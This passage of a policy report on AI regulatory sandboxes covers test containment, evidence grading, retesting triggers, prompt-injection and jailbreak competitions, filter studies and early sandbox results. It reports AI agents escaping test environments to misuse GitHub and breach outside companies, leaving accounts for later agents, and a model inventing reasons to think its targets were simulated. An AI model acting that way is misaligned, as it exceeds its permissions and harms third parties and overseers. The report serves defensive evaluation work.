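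None of these tests took place in a regulatory sandbox. A laboratory and a government institute were measuring how well frontier models could hack with safeguards switched off, so the rate of ten runs in 122 can't be used to estimate how often a hiring tool would attack someone. AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. But the failures in the environments could easily occur in a sandbox project, whatever the application does. A company can wrongly believe its test machines are offline, trust a contractor's configuration without checking it, or read the logs only after the test. AISI's judgement about internet access was outdated, and a provider could make the same mistake by putting a stronger model into an environment it designed for a weaker one.

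### Containing the test

Instructions in a prompt do not isolate the test environment. The Australian Signals Directorate, in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's own safeguards. AISI (2026) concluded in October that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Both were writing about tests of hacking ability, but network rules are just as useful for the benefits tool. They are also easier to set, because the tool has no reason to browse the web.

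Complete isolation is often impossible for a small company because its application sends requests to a language model on the supplier's computers. In that case, the network should allow only that connection. Before the first run, and after every change to the configuration, someone should try to reach an ordinary public website from each test machine. If the page loads, the test should not start. This check takes a few minutes, and the company should do it even if a contractor built the environment. An official from the competent authority could watch the check.

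Red teaming makes containment more important, because a successful attack causes the harm the testers are looking for. If a doctored payslip gets an application to email a claimant's file to a stranger, a working mail server will deliver it. The test environment should have a dummy mail server that stores messages without sending them, and accounts that exist only for the test. The Australian guidance recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke, so a password that an agent copies might no longer work the next day.

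The team should also wipe the environment between runs. One of AISI's agents left public messages for other agents working on the same task, along with accounts that later agents found and used. This containment failure also spoiled the measurement, because the later runs were no longer separate trials.

Tests should start with made-up claimants, since a leak of their data can't hurt them. But an invented address at an ordinary email provider may belong to a real person, so testers should use the domains reserved for examples. Synthetic records generated from real files can reproduce details of those files, and the provider should check for that before calling the data anonymous. If the test needs personal data, the safeguards in Article 59 are sensible even for projects outside that article. Removing names isn't enough, because someone like a foster parent of five in a small village is easy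 to identify from the rest of the claim.

A person or program must monitor the test while it runs and be able to stop it. For the benefits tool, the monitor should raise an alarm if the tool tries to contact any address except the model supplier's, or opens a file that doesn't belong to the current claim. Reviewing the logs afterwards is still worthwhile. Anthropic's experience suggests that the provider should keep a list of every run, with its model version and network access, so that reviewers don't have to guess which runs matter.

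The sandbox plan should set out in advance the conditions for stopping the test. Any tester should be able to stop it without asking a manager, because the authority may not be able to suspend a test quickly outside office hours. The stop should cover every run that shares the environment. AISI halted all related evaluations after finding one bad run, and Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. Both were right to stop before they understood the cause, because the same fault might have affected the other runs. The test should restart only after the provider has found the cause and tested the repair, and the authority has agreed.

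After an incident, the affected people or organisations need to be told first if they can still protect themselves. AISI notified GitHub, the software platform its agents had misused, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. It published its account a week after the alert. A sandbox participant would also need to tell the competent authority, and the model's supplier if the model contributed. If personal data leaked in a way that puts people at risk, the participant would also need to tell the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours.

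Participants shouldn't rely on the AI Act to settle these requirements. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. A clause in the sandbox plan can require participants to report such incidents whether or not the Act applies. It should also cover near misses, such as a blocked attempt to contact an outside address, because these may be the only warning before a block fails.

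### What a test result can support

A perfectly contained test may still reveal very little about later use. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), completing a task proves that a system has that ability, and its score predicts how it will do on more tasks from the same set, but it is much less clear how far the result carries over to another context. If the benefits tool gets 98% of made-up claims right, it should do about as well on another batch from the same generator, but not necessarily on real claims.

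An unrealistic test can make a system look more dangerous or more reliable than it would be in use. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in three of ten attempts. Infosecurity Magazine reports in *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* that AISI warned its networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders or defensive software. That test may overstate the danger to a well-defended company, whereas testing the benefits tool on tidy, typed documents would probably overstate its accuracy.

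*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) offers a systematic way to decide which conclusions a test supports. The three Fujitsu researchers mostly use "sandbox" to mean what this report calls a test environment, and they rate the evidence it produces on fifteen dimensions. They designed these largely for robots, vehicles and industrial plants, so some hardly matter for office software. The last column of the table below applies the dimensions to the benefits tool.

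| Dimension | What it covers | For the benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and world fidelity | Match between test inputs and surroundings and real ones | Documents as messy as claimants' own |
| Controllability | Range of scenarios, faults and attacks that testers can set up | Different incomes, languages and forgeries |
| Observability | What the logs and monitors capture | Every step from upload to decision |
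| Containment | Limits on harm | No route to real files or email |
| Reproducibility | Whether someone can rerun the test | A fixed model version and saved claims |
| Scenario portability | Whether scenarios work in other test systems | Another office can reuse the claims |
| Timing fidelity | Realistic delays and deadlines | Rarely critical |
| Network realism | Realistic connections and traffic | Links to tax and housing records |
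| Actuator and plant realism | Behaviour of the machinery under control | Not relevant |
| Hardware and software integration | Use of the real product's components | The version the office will install |
| Transfer evidence | Measured agreement between test and real results | Made-up claims compared with a live trial |
| Attack and fault injection | Credible attacks and faults | Doctored payslips, missing records |
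| Scalability | Whether testers can afford enough runs | Thousands of claims |
| Openness and auditability | Whether outsiders can inspect the evidence | Limited if the supplier's model is closed |
| Governance records | Approvals, risk records and audit trails | The sandbox plan and exit report |

Singh and colleagues grade each dimension as strong, moderate, weak or absent for a particular claim. If public evidence is too thin to tell, they treat the dimension as absent when deciding what the test supports. They then ask which dimensions are necessary, meaning that a failure in any one of them would invalidate the argument for the claim. If *e*(*d*) is the grade for dimension *d*, the support for claim *D* can be no stronger than

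*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), taken over every dimension *d* that is necessary for *D*.

A chain of evidence is therefore as strong as its weakest necessary link, and improving any other link changes nothing.

One of their four worked examples concerns agents that use websites and other software tools. WebArena and ToolSandbox are test environments that provide copies of web applications and simulated tools. Suppose an agent completes most of its tasks there, and its provider claims that it is safe to use with people's real accounts. If the testers kept complete records and fixed all the versions, observability and reproducibility are strong. If they left out prompt injection and actions that can't be undone, the evidence on attacks and on transfer to real consequences is weak. The tests provide no evidence that permission controls would restrain the agent on a real account, so containment is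 rated "absent". Because the lowest of these ratings is "absent", the provider's claim has no support, and another 10,000 successful tasks would not change that. The tests do support a smaller claim, that the agent can complete these tasks with these simulated tools.

This rule is compatible with layered defence, in which a strong safeguard can make up for a weak one, because it applies only to evidence that the argument can't do without. A good safeguard can change which evidence that is. If the benefits tool has no way to send letters, nobody has to prove that its model would never try to send one. But the office then needs evidence that the restriction works, since Singh and colleagues rightly give no credit for a safeguard merely because it exists.

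The rule is useful but fairly crude. A claim with one weak grade gets the same rating as a claim with five, and even a full set of strong grades doesn't prove that the application is safe. The grades are also judgements, which the researchers base on published descriptions of test environments rather than new experiments. The bigger practical risk is that a provider will leave an awkward dimension off the list of necessary ones. Singh and colleagues forbid this, but in a regulatory sandbox the authority should enforce the prohibition.

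A provider may also narrow its claim until the evidence is strong enough to support it, as long as the exit report contains the narrow claim. For example, a conformity assessor can use "Version 3.2 decided 1,960 of 2,000 made-up claims correctly, and nobody tested it on handwritten documents", but "The tool was tested successfully in the sandbox" is far too broad. Singh and colleagues add that an exit report can mislead by omitting failed scenarios, even if every record it includes is authentic. They also warn against treating participation in a regulatory sandbox as technical validation.

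### How use differs from the test

The people in a trial often differ from the people who will later depend on the product. Suppose the benefits tool makes mistakes in 2% of claims from people who write the official language fluently and 12% of claims from those who don't. If the second group makes up 5% of the trial but 30% of the office's claimants, the same tool will have an overall error rate of 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.5% in the trial and 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 12% = 5% in use.

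The consent rules for live trials could make this worse. People who distrust the benefits office or can't follow a consent form are probably less likely to consent, and they may also be the ones whose documents the tool misreads. The provider should still ask for consent, but it should report errors separately for each group, so that the office can recalculate the total for its own claimants, and recruit more people from small groups. A trial of 400 claims with 5% from less fluent writers has only 20 such claims, too few to tell a 12% error rate from a 5% one.

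Short trials miss rare and seasonal problems. Suppose the tool wrongly recommends a refusal that leads to eviction in one claim in 10,000. A four-week trial with 2,000 claims has only an 18% chance of including at least one such error (1 − 0.9999^2000), yet an office that decides 30,000 claims a year should expect about three annually. A trial in October also won't include the annual change in benefit rates or the summer's seasonal workers. Running old claims from different months through the tool would help find seasonal problems, but not rare errors that no one has yet noticed in the old files.

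Staff also behave differently during a trial. Caseworkers know that an authority is interested in their decisions, and they may have more time and better support than they will a year later. Singh and colleagues point out that people can hide a system's failures by correcting them, so a good trial result may partly reflect the caseworkers' effort. The exit report should therefore record how often they had to correct the tool and how many claims each caseworker handled.

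Models may also behave differently when they conclude that they are being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it targeted were simulated.

The most predictable difference is that the model will change. A supplier may improve a language model, withdraw the old version or alter its filters within months of the provider's exit from the sandbox. The new version may be better on average and still be worse for this product. Suppose each version gets 20 of the same 1,000 test claims wrong, but only five of the errors are the same. The error rate is still 2%, yet the new version gets 15 claims wrong that the old one got right. If 12 of those come from self-employed people, the update has moved much of the harm onto one group. Comparing the two totals would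 not reveal this, so the provider has to compare the results claim by claim.

### When to test again

A provider that had to repeat the whole sandbox exercise after every small change would waste effort and might put off security repairs. It is better to fit the scope of the retest to the change. The following triggers for retesting would suit the benefits tool, and most would suit other high-risk applications built on a language model.

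| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates or replaces the model | The fixed test claims, the doctored documents, a new round of adaptive attacks and the isolation check |
| The tool gains a permission, a connection or a new type of document | Attacks through the new route, assuming that the model reading the documents is compromised |
| The provider changes the model's instructions, a filter or a policy | The fixed claims and every attack that has ever succeeded |
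| The office extends the tool to a new language, region or benefit | Error rates for the new claimants, first on made-up claims and then in a limited live trial |
| Caseworkers get more claims each or begin approving them in bulk | The planted errors |
| Researchers publish an attack that might work on the tool | That attack, with time for testers to adapt it |
| Refusal rates or incoming documents drift past an agreed limit | Independent decisions on a sample of recent claims |
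| A serious incident or near miss occurs | Every test that should have predicted it |

These triggers are deliberately broader than the legal test of substantial modification. A new filter may not require a new conformity assessment, but it is worth an afternoon of automated tests to find out whether it blocks Polish payslips. If the retest results cross an exit threshold, the provider should tell the office and suspend the affected function until the provider has fixed it.

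The provider may not learn of some of these changes unless its contracts require notice. The sample conditions already require the model's supplier to give 30 days' notice, and the office should also have to report when each caseworker gets more claims. The provider should also run the same few dozen claims every day to detect changes the supplier hasn't reported. Thirty days may be enough to test a new model, but not to redesign the product if the model fails. Before signing the contract, the provider should therefore ask how long the old version will remain available. If the answer is only a month, it should keep a second supplier's model tested and ready.

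## How well do red teaming and layered defences work?

Skilled attackers find faults in nearly every AI system they test, and there is fairly good evidence that developers can use those findings to make attacks slower and more expensive. The experiments in this section don't show whether fewer people are harmed as a result, because they only measured attacks on test systems. None of them counted wrongful refusals, leaked files or injured patients before and after a fix.

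Most of these studies also tested general-purpose models, not finished products. Some used prompt injection, the main worry for a tool that reads CVs or payslips. Others used jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get help that a model's developer trained it to refuse, such as weapons instructions. Job applicants are unlikely to seek that kind of help from a hiring tool, but jailbreak tests are still relevant here because they provide some of the most careful measurements of filters.

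### Public competitions

In spring 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents in 44 simulated settings, including a medical assistant that could open other patients' records. The agents ran on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts. More than 62,000 of them got an agent to break its rules, and every model failed repeatedly.

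Instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for instructions the attacker typed directly. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The success rate per attempt was only 3.4% overall (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts), because a session can presumably contain several attempts. Anyone comparing attack success rates from two reports should check the denominators.

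*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, which set a harder task. In most of its scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user didn't reveal it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scenarios, the models, the definition of success and the unit of counting had all changed since the first competition, so the fall from 27% to below 9% doesn't measure a year's progress.

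Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, which suggests that the attackers weren't running out of faults to find. Even Claude Opus 4.5, with an attack success rate of 0.5%, failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran successful attacks on models they were not written for. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model in the competition. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, notes the same asymmetry in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. A provider reusing other people's attacks should therefore look for ones that beat strong models, because surviving attacks that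 beat weak models is little evidence that a system is secure.

The competition gave attackers some unrealistic advantages. They could read the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a benefits claimant could do neither. On the other hand, they had to succeed in a single turn, and the organisers had switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models. A few very skilled participants accounted for a large share of the successes. AI developers helped sponsor the event, but favouritism by the attackers is unlikely because the organisers hid the models' names from them. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition now runs regularly, and its latest round was in August 2026.

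### Known and new attacks

Competitions don't show how much a test misses when it uses only old attacks, but CAISI measured this in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). The target was an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting prompt injection. In AgentDojo's simulated office, the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

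A provider that ran the standard benchmark in late 2024 would have reported that about one in nine attacks succeeded, when a competent team could have succeeded with four in five. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's simulated bank, travel agency and chat service, although the testers had designed them for its simulated office.

CAISI also repeated attacks on five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost never all fail, and the rate would have been close to 100%. Some tasks evidently stayed difficult however often the testers tried. The average doesn't show this, or that the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files.

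The model in that experiment is now old, so the exact percentages are not evidence about current products. The general pattern has held up better, and many defences that stop known attacks still weaken against adaptive attackers. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), adaptive attackers accounted for most of the attacks that still succeeded.

### People and programs as testers

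In July 2026, researchers at the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI compared automated with expert-guided testing in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). They started with 67 known jailbreak techniques. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and experts combined them into 500 more. The researchers tried all 1,500 attacks on four leading models and counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

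Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks (6%) and 385 of the 500 expert attacks (77%) met this standard. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 random attacks (2%) and 231 expert attacks (46%) did. An expert attack was therefore roughly 12 times as likely as a random one to work on Grok and 26 times as likely to work on Gemini.

The experts did better mostly by finding more ways through the same weak points. Random and expert attacks did well in almost exactly the same areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A small company could reasonably run a cheap automated search to find out where its product is weak, then pay an expert to find out how weak. However, the experts were limited to the same 67 techniques as the program, so the experiment couldn't show what they would have invented without that restriction. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% suggests that the restriction could matter a lot.

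Automated testing has a clearer advantage when testers need to compare models or repeat a test on every new release. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI gave six models the same 1,849 requests for help with hacking. The worst, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), gave usable offensive help on 44% of them. Every closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. Gray Swan, the company that hosts the competitions, publishes similar figures for new releases in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. Scale AI and Gray Swan both sell testing, and an AI model judged Scale AI's results. Single-attempt rates also understate the risk from models that refuse at first but give help after several attempts.

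Red teams in industry usually attack finished products, which is closer to what a sandbox needs. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) presents lessons and case studies from Microsoft's attacks on more than 100 products as whole systems. These are useful for planning an exercise, but they can't show how many faults a typical exercise misses or whether another team would have found the same ones. That would require two teams to attack the same product independently and compare the faults they found.

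### Filters

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the benefits and drawbacks of a filter. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen user messages and the main model's answers, and block anything they score as too dangerous. To train them, developers use a language model to generate examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called the "constitution".

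In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of a safeguard, and summaries often combine the results. For the prototype, they invited 405 people to try to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offering prizes of up to $15,000. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had found a single technique that got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical.

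The later version was much less obstructive. It increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the earlier version, so those results and the small increase in refusals come from different systems.

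A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported further attacks on the older design and three successors. An attack counted as a serious fault if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Serious faults per 100,000 test queries | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (older filters = 100) |
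|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate filters for questions and answers | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| A probe of the model's internal activity, backed by a filter | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The lower cost is the most convincing result. The newest design costs 3.5% as much as the older filters, so if those added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the newest design adds less than 1%.

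The security gain is less certain because serious faults were so rare. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the newest design and found one. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The main models, the questions and the bounty rules also changed between some of the tests. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. To their credit, the researchers, who all work for Anthropic, disclosed this.

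They also tested whether a second safeguard helps most when it fails in different ways from the first. The probe and a small filter made mistakes on different attacks more often than two filters did. Combining the probe with the small filter stopped more attacks than combining two filters, and used less compute. The researchers set each component's weight using the same attacks they used to score the result, which makes it look slightly better than it should. But equal weights did nearly as well, so the main finding is probably sound.

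One fault in the 2025 test was a software error, not a misclassification by the filters. It let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, perhaps a hundred words, after the output filter had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to this error, which a test of the filter alone would have missed.

### Combined defences

Outsiders have tested layered safeguards, including trained refusals, filters and monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but that some systems had become much harder to break. For one system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a publicly known technique that unlocked help with biological weapons. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more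 than seven hours and had to invent a new technique. The institute links this improvement to extra layers of safeguards and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

The comparison covers only two systems and one subject, so it doesn't establish a trend. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that biological misuse took five hours to unlock and other harmful content only 10 minutes. Developers had built stronger defences against the misuse that worried them most. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that his team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT. Strong defences delayed these attackers by five or six hours, which would deter casual attackers but not a criminal group.

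The FAR.AI test gave more favourable results for two of its four models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for either model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one by random search, if one exists, would cost an attacker more than $14,000, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5. These results are compatible with the British ones because Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that learn from a model's responses, while the institute's experts are free to adapt.

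Neither set of tests isolates the effect of layering, because the companies with the stronger systems also spent more on training their models to refuse and on finding faults early. Any of these could explain the difference.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest held in September 2025, with 217 active players and 11 challenges. About 98% of players completed the introductory task, which had a simple safeguard, and about 34% completed the final one, which had several steps of defence. This suggests that layered defences may be harder to break, but the final task differed in other ways too, and some players may have lost interest by then. Even with layered defences, about a third of players got through.

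### From faults to repairs

Finding a fault improves a product only if somebody repairs it and the repair works. Developers can act quickly, although the speed of a fix doesn't show how well it works. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, under some conditions, let an attacker control a session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI released fixes within one business day.

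Anthropic's filters provide the fullest record of this cycle. Red teamers found that the older design was vulnerable to harmful requests split into harmless-looking parts and to answers in coded language. The developers replaced the separate question and answer filters with one that reads both together, and a new round of attacks found serious faults at about half the previous rate. This evidence is again limited by the small number of faults, 13 before the change and two after it (in about a third as many queries). Burges Salmon adds that tests by the British and American institutes also led Anthropic to change its filters' architecture.

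Repairs can also fix one area without helping in others. Among experts' combinations, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, including chemistry and hacking, they found as many as before or more. It isn't clear whether red teaming prompted the change. A sandbox authority that checks only whether the reported faults are gone would have approved Grok 4.5 as an improvement.

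The evidence suggests that fixing the weaknesses red teams find can make similar attacks harder, but it doesn't show that a product is safe once the provider has fixed them all.

### From repairs to less harm

Several more things would have to happen before an attack that succeeds in a test could injure someone. UK AISI warns that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. The jailbreak used to get past the filters can also make the answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two styles of jailbreak to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

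An attacker whom one model refuses can also try another, as Timm and colleagues point out, and has good reason to when prices range from $58 to more than $14,000. Repairing one general model may therefore prevent less misuse than its test results suggest. This objection is much weaker for high-risk applications. An applicant who wants a particular job has to get past that employer's tool, so a weaker tool at another company does not help. In this respect, repairing a hiring tool may do more good than repairing a chatbot.

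However, attacks may account for only a small part of the harm an application does. The benefits office in the earlier example receives 30,000 claims and 100 documents with hidden instructions a year. If repairs cut the success rate of these injections from 8.5% to 0.5%, the highest and lowest rates in the 2026 competition, successful attacks would fall from eight or nine a year to about one every two years. If the tool also wrongly recommends refusing 1% of claims, it puts 300 households at risk each year without any attacker. Reducing those mistakes by a tenth would protect 30 of them. Attacks matter more if a single injection can expose every claimant's file, so an authority needs to know the consequences of each fault as well as how often attacks that exploit it succeed.

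UK AISI has proposed a way to connect safeguard tests with risk. In its worked example, a hypothetical developer asks a red team to estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then argues step by step from that estimate to the risk of releasing the product. This is a clear improvement on presenting a success rate alone, but the conclusion about harm still depends on assumptions about how many attackers there are and what they would do.

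Applications like the benefits tool can be studied more directly. An agency with 40 offices could give a repaired version to 20 of them, chosen at random, and to the rest three months later. It could then compare wrongful refusals overturned on appeal, late payments and data leaks between the two groups. Common harms would show up, but serious leaks would probably be too rare, so the agency would also have to count near misses. If a fault is already known to be dangerous, the agency should repair the tool in every office at once, because leaving half of them unprotected would be indefensible.

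### Security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined recent red teaming exercises in the AI industry and surveyed the research literature. They found significant disagreement over what red teaming means and what role it can play in regulation. They argued that treating it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel protected without protecting them.

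They criticised exaggerated claims about red teaming but accepted that companies may use it effectively behind closed doors. They also offered a bank of questions to help people plan and report exercises better. In its account of red teaming 100 products, Microsoft acknowledges scepticism about the practice and responds from experience, describing how its testers imitate real attacks on complete systems. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks red teaming is only a performance, but it is less useful against the complaint that outsiders can't check the results, because Microsoft was testing its own products.

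Later work has addressed that complaint more directly. CAISI published its improvements to AgentDojo so that others could use them. Dziemian and colleagues released the software for their competition, along with 95 of the attacks. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard specifies a set of known attack techniques and how to combine them, and a model fails if any combination reliably gets dangerous help from it. FAR.AI says that failing shows a model lacks defences other companies already use, but that passing doesn't mean it is secure.

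Full reproducibility would require publishing the attacks, which would help criminals and let developers patch the exact wording without fixing the weakness. Dziemian and colleagues therefore withheld most of theirs and offered to run the full set for researchers who ask. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to keep them out of training data. Outsiders must therefore trust the organisation that holds the attacks, although less than they would have to trust a company testing itself.

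Results vary even with the same attack and the same model. Many of the competition's successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model. A single failed replication therefore doesn't show that the first team was wrong.

Feffer and colleagues' charge of security theatre is fair for exercises that don't disclose who attacked, for how long, with what access and what would have counted as failure. It doesn't fit the experiments above, most of which reported these details and produced some embarrassing results. Published standards could still become theatre if developers train their models to resist only the listed techniques. FAR.AI plans to revise its standard periodically, which should help if the revisions outpace this training.

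### Hiring, credit and medical applications

Several findings probably carry over to high-risk applications built on language models. Such an application is likely to be vulnerable to prompt injection if it reads material from outsiders. The competitions included healthcare and finance scenarios, and CAISI's office attacks worked in a simulated bank. In the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded seventeen times as often against the worst model as against the best, and UK AISI found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. A company choosing a model for a hiring tool should therefore compare security test results, because the most capable model may not be more secure.

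The percentages from the competition don't carry over to other systems. A hiring tool that can only produce a score can't be made to send emails, so its rate for that kind of harm is zero. But the same tool might be much easier to influence than an agent in the competition, because moving an applicant from twelfth place to fourth takes only a small change in score and leaves no suspicious action in the logs. A job applicant also knows less about the system than the competitors did and may have only one try per vacancy, though applicants can apply for many jobs and share what works.

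The results for filters are the hardest to transfer to CV screening. Anthropic's classifiers screen for detailed weapons information, which almost no ordinary user needs. UK AISI suggests that misuse with few legitimate counterparts may be easier to block without obstructing honest users. Dishonest CVs, however, closely resemble honest ones, since both praise the applicant. A filter for hidden instructions might still work well, but one for exaggerated experience would probably flag many honest applicants too. Developers can't assume that a CV filter would block 95% of attacks while raising refusals by only 0.38 percentage points unless they measure both on realistic CVs.

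Many credit and medical products don't use a language model, and for these the success rates from experiments on chatbots and agents are not useful even as a rough guide. Their providers need results from products of the same kind. For a credit model that uses only numbers, the red team would look for ways applicants could change those numbers, such as moving debt between accounts the week before applying. For software that reads scans, testers would need altered images, and scans from different machines and from patients unlike those in the training data.

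## What have the sandboxes run so far shown?

Regulatory sandboxes have so far published few test results, though providers of hiring, credit and medical products need results from products like their own. Britain's medicines regulator has released detailed figures from a company's test attacks on its own product, and Utah has released doctors' assessments of an AI system that renews prescriptions. Spain and Germany have mostly produced guidance on complying with the law. None of these accounts compares participants with similar companies outside the sandbox, so they cannot show that taking part made a product safer.

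| Scheme | Participants | Technical testing | Attacks | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 12 high-risk systems, 11 of which finished | Simulated conformity assessments | None mentioned | 16 guides |
| Germany's pilot | Two medical-device companies | None | None | Legal and organisational lessons |
| EUSAiR (EU-funded) | Room for up to 90 projects | Real or simulated environments | Not stated | Not stated |
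| UK AI Airlock, second phase | Seven medical products | Three products; workshops for the other four | At least one company attacked its own product | Case studies with figures |
| UK AI Live Testing | 15 places for financial firms | Live use, with help from a testing company | Not stated | Evaluation due in early 2027 |
| Singapore's pilot | 17 organisations | Outside testers examined each application | Adversarial cases in some tests | A report on testing methods |
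| Utah's prescription pilot | One company | Doctors review the AI's decisions | Outsiders attacked a related chatbot | Agreement rates |

### Spain, Germany and the EU-funded pilots

Spain opened its sandbox in April 2025, received 44 applications and chose 12 high-risk systems from six sectors, including employment, biometrics and healthcare. AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) describes simulated conformity assessments that covered governance (such as risk records and human oversight) and technical performance (such as robustness, error rates and demographic bias). The announcement doesn't mention attacks, although the cybersecurity guide from the same project recommends a red team.

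Eleven systems finished, and their developers received diplomas at a closing event in June 2026. *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2026) lists three phases: training and advice, analysis and adaptation of the systems, and checks against the AI Act. Neither announcement gives a test result for any system, reports what a company changed, or explains what happened to the twelfth system. The guides, the project's main public result, can help companies that never took part, but they don't show how well the employment systems in the sandbox performed.

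The German pilot did not reach the testing stage. The Bundesnetzagentur, a federal regulator, ran it in 2025 with the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse. Two medical-device companies took part for about five months. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*, both products were at an early stage and had no test data that complied with the law. The authorities therefore focused on how the AI Act overlaps with medical-device and data protection law, and each company received recommendations and a roadmap.

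The pilot's final report sensibly concludes from this that authorities should check for usable test data before they admit a company, and that the company should bring software that is ready to test but can still be changed. It also suggests that a company could return at different stages, first for legal advice and later for a technical check just before launch. That would have suited both German participants. But the report states that AI Act sandboxes are mainly for settling legal questions, not for checking technical feasibility. If other authorities take the same view, most participants will get legal advice but no red teaming.

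EUSAiR, a two-year EU project, was meant to give sandbox authorities more practical experience. Its pilots offered companies real or simulated environments for testing compliance with the AI Act. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the pilot phase was scheduled for October 2025 to June 2026 and had room for up to 90 projects, though fewer may have been tested.

### A medical note-taker in Britain's AI Airlock

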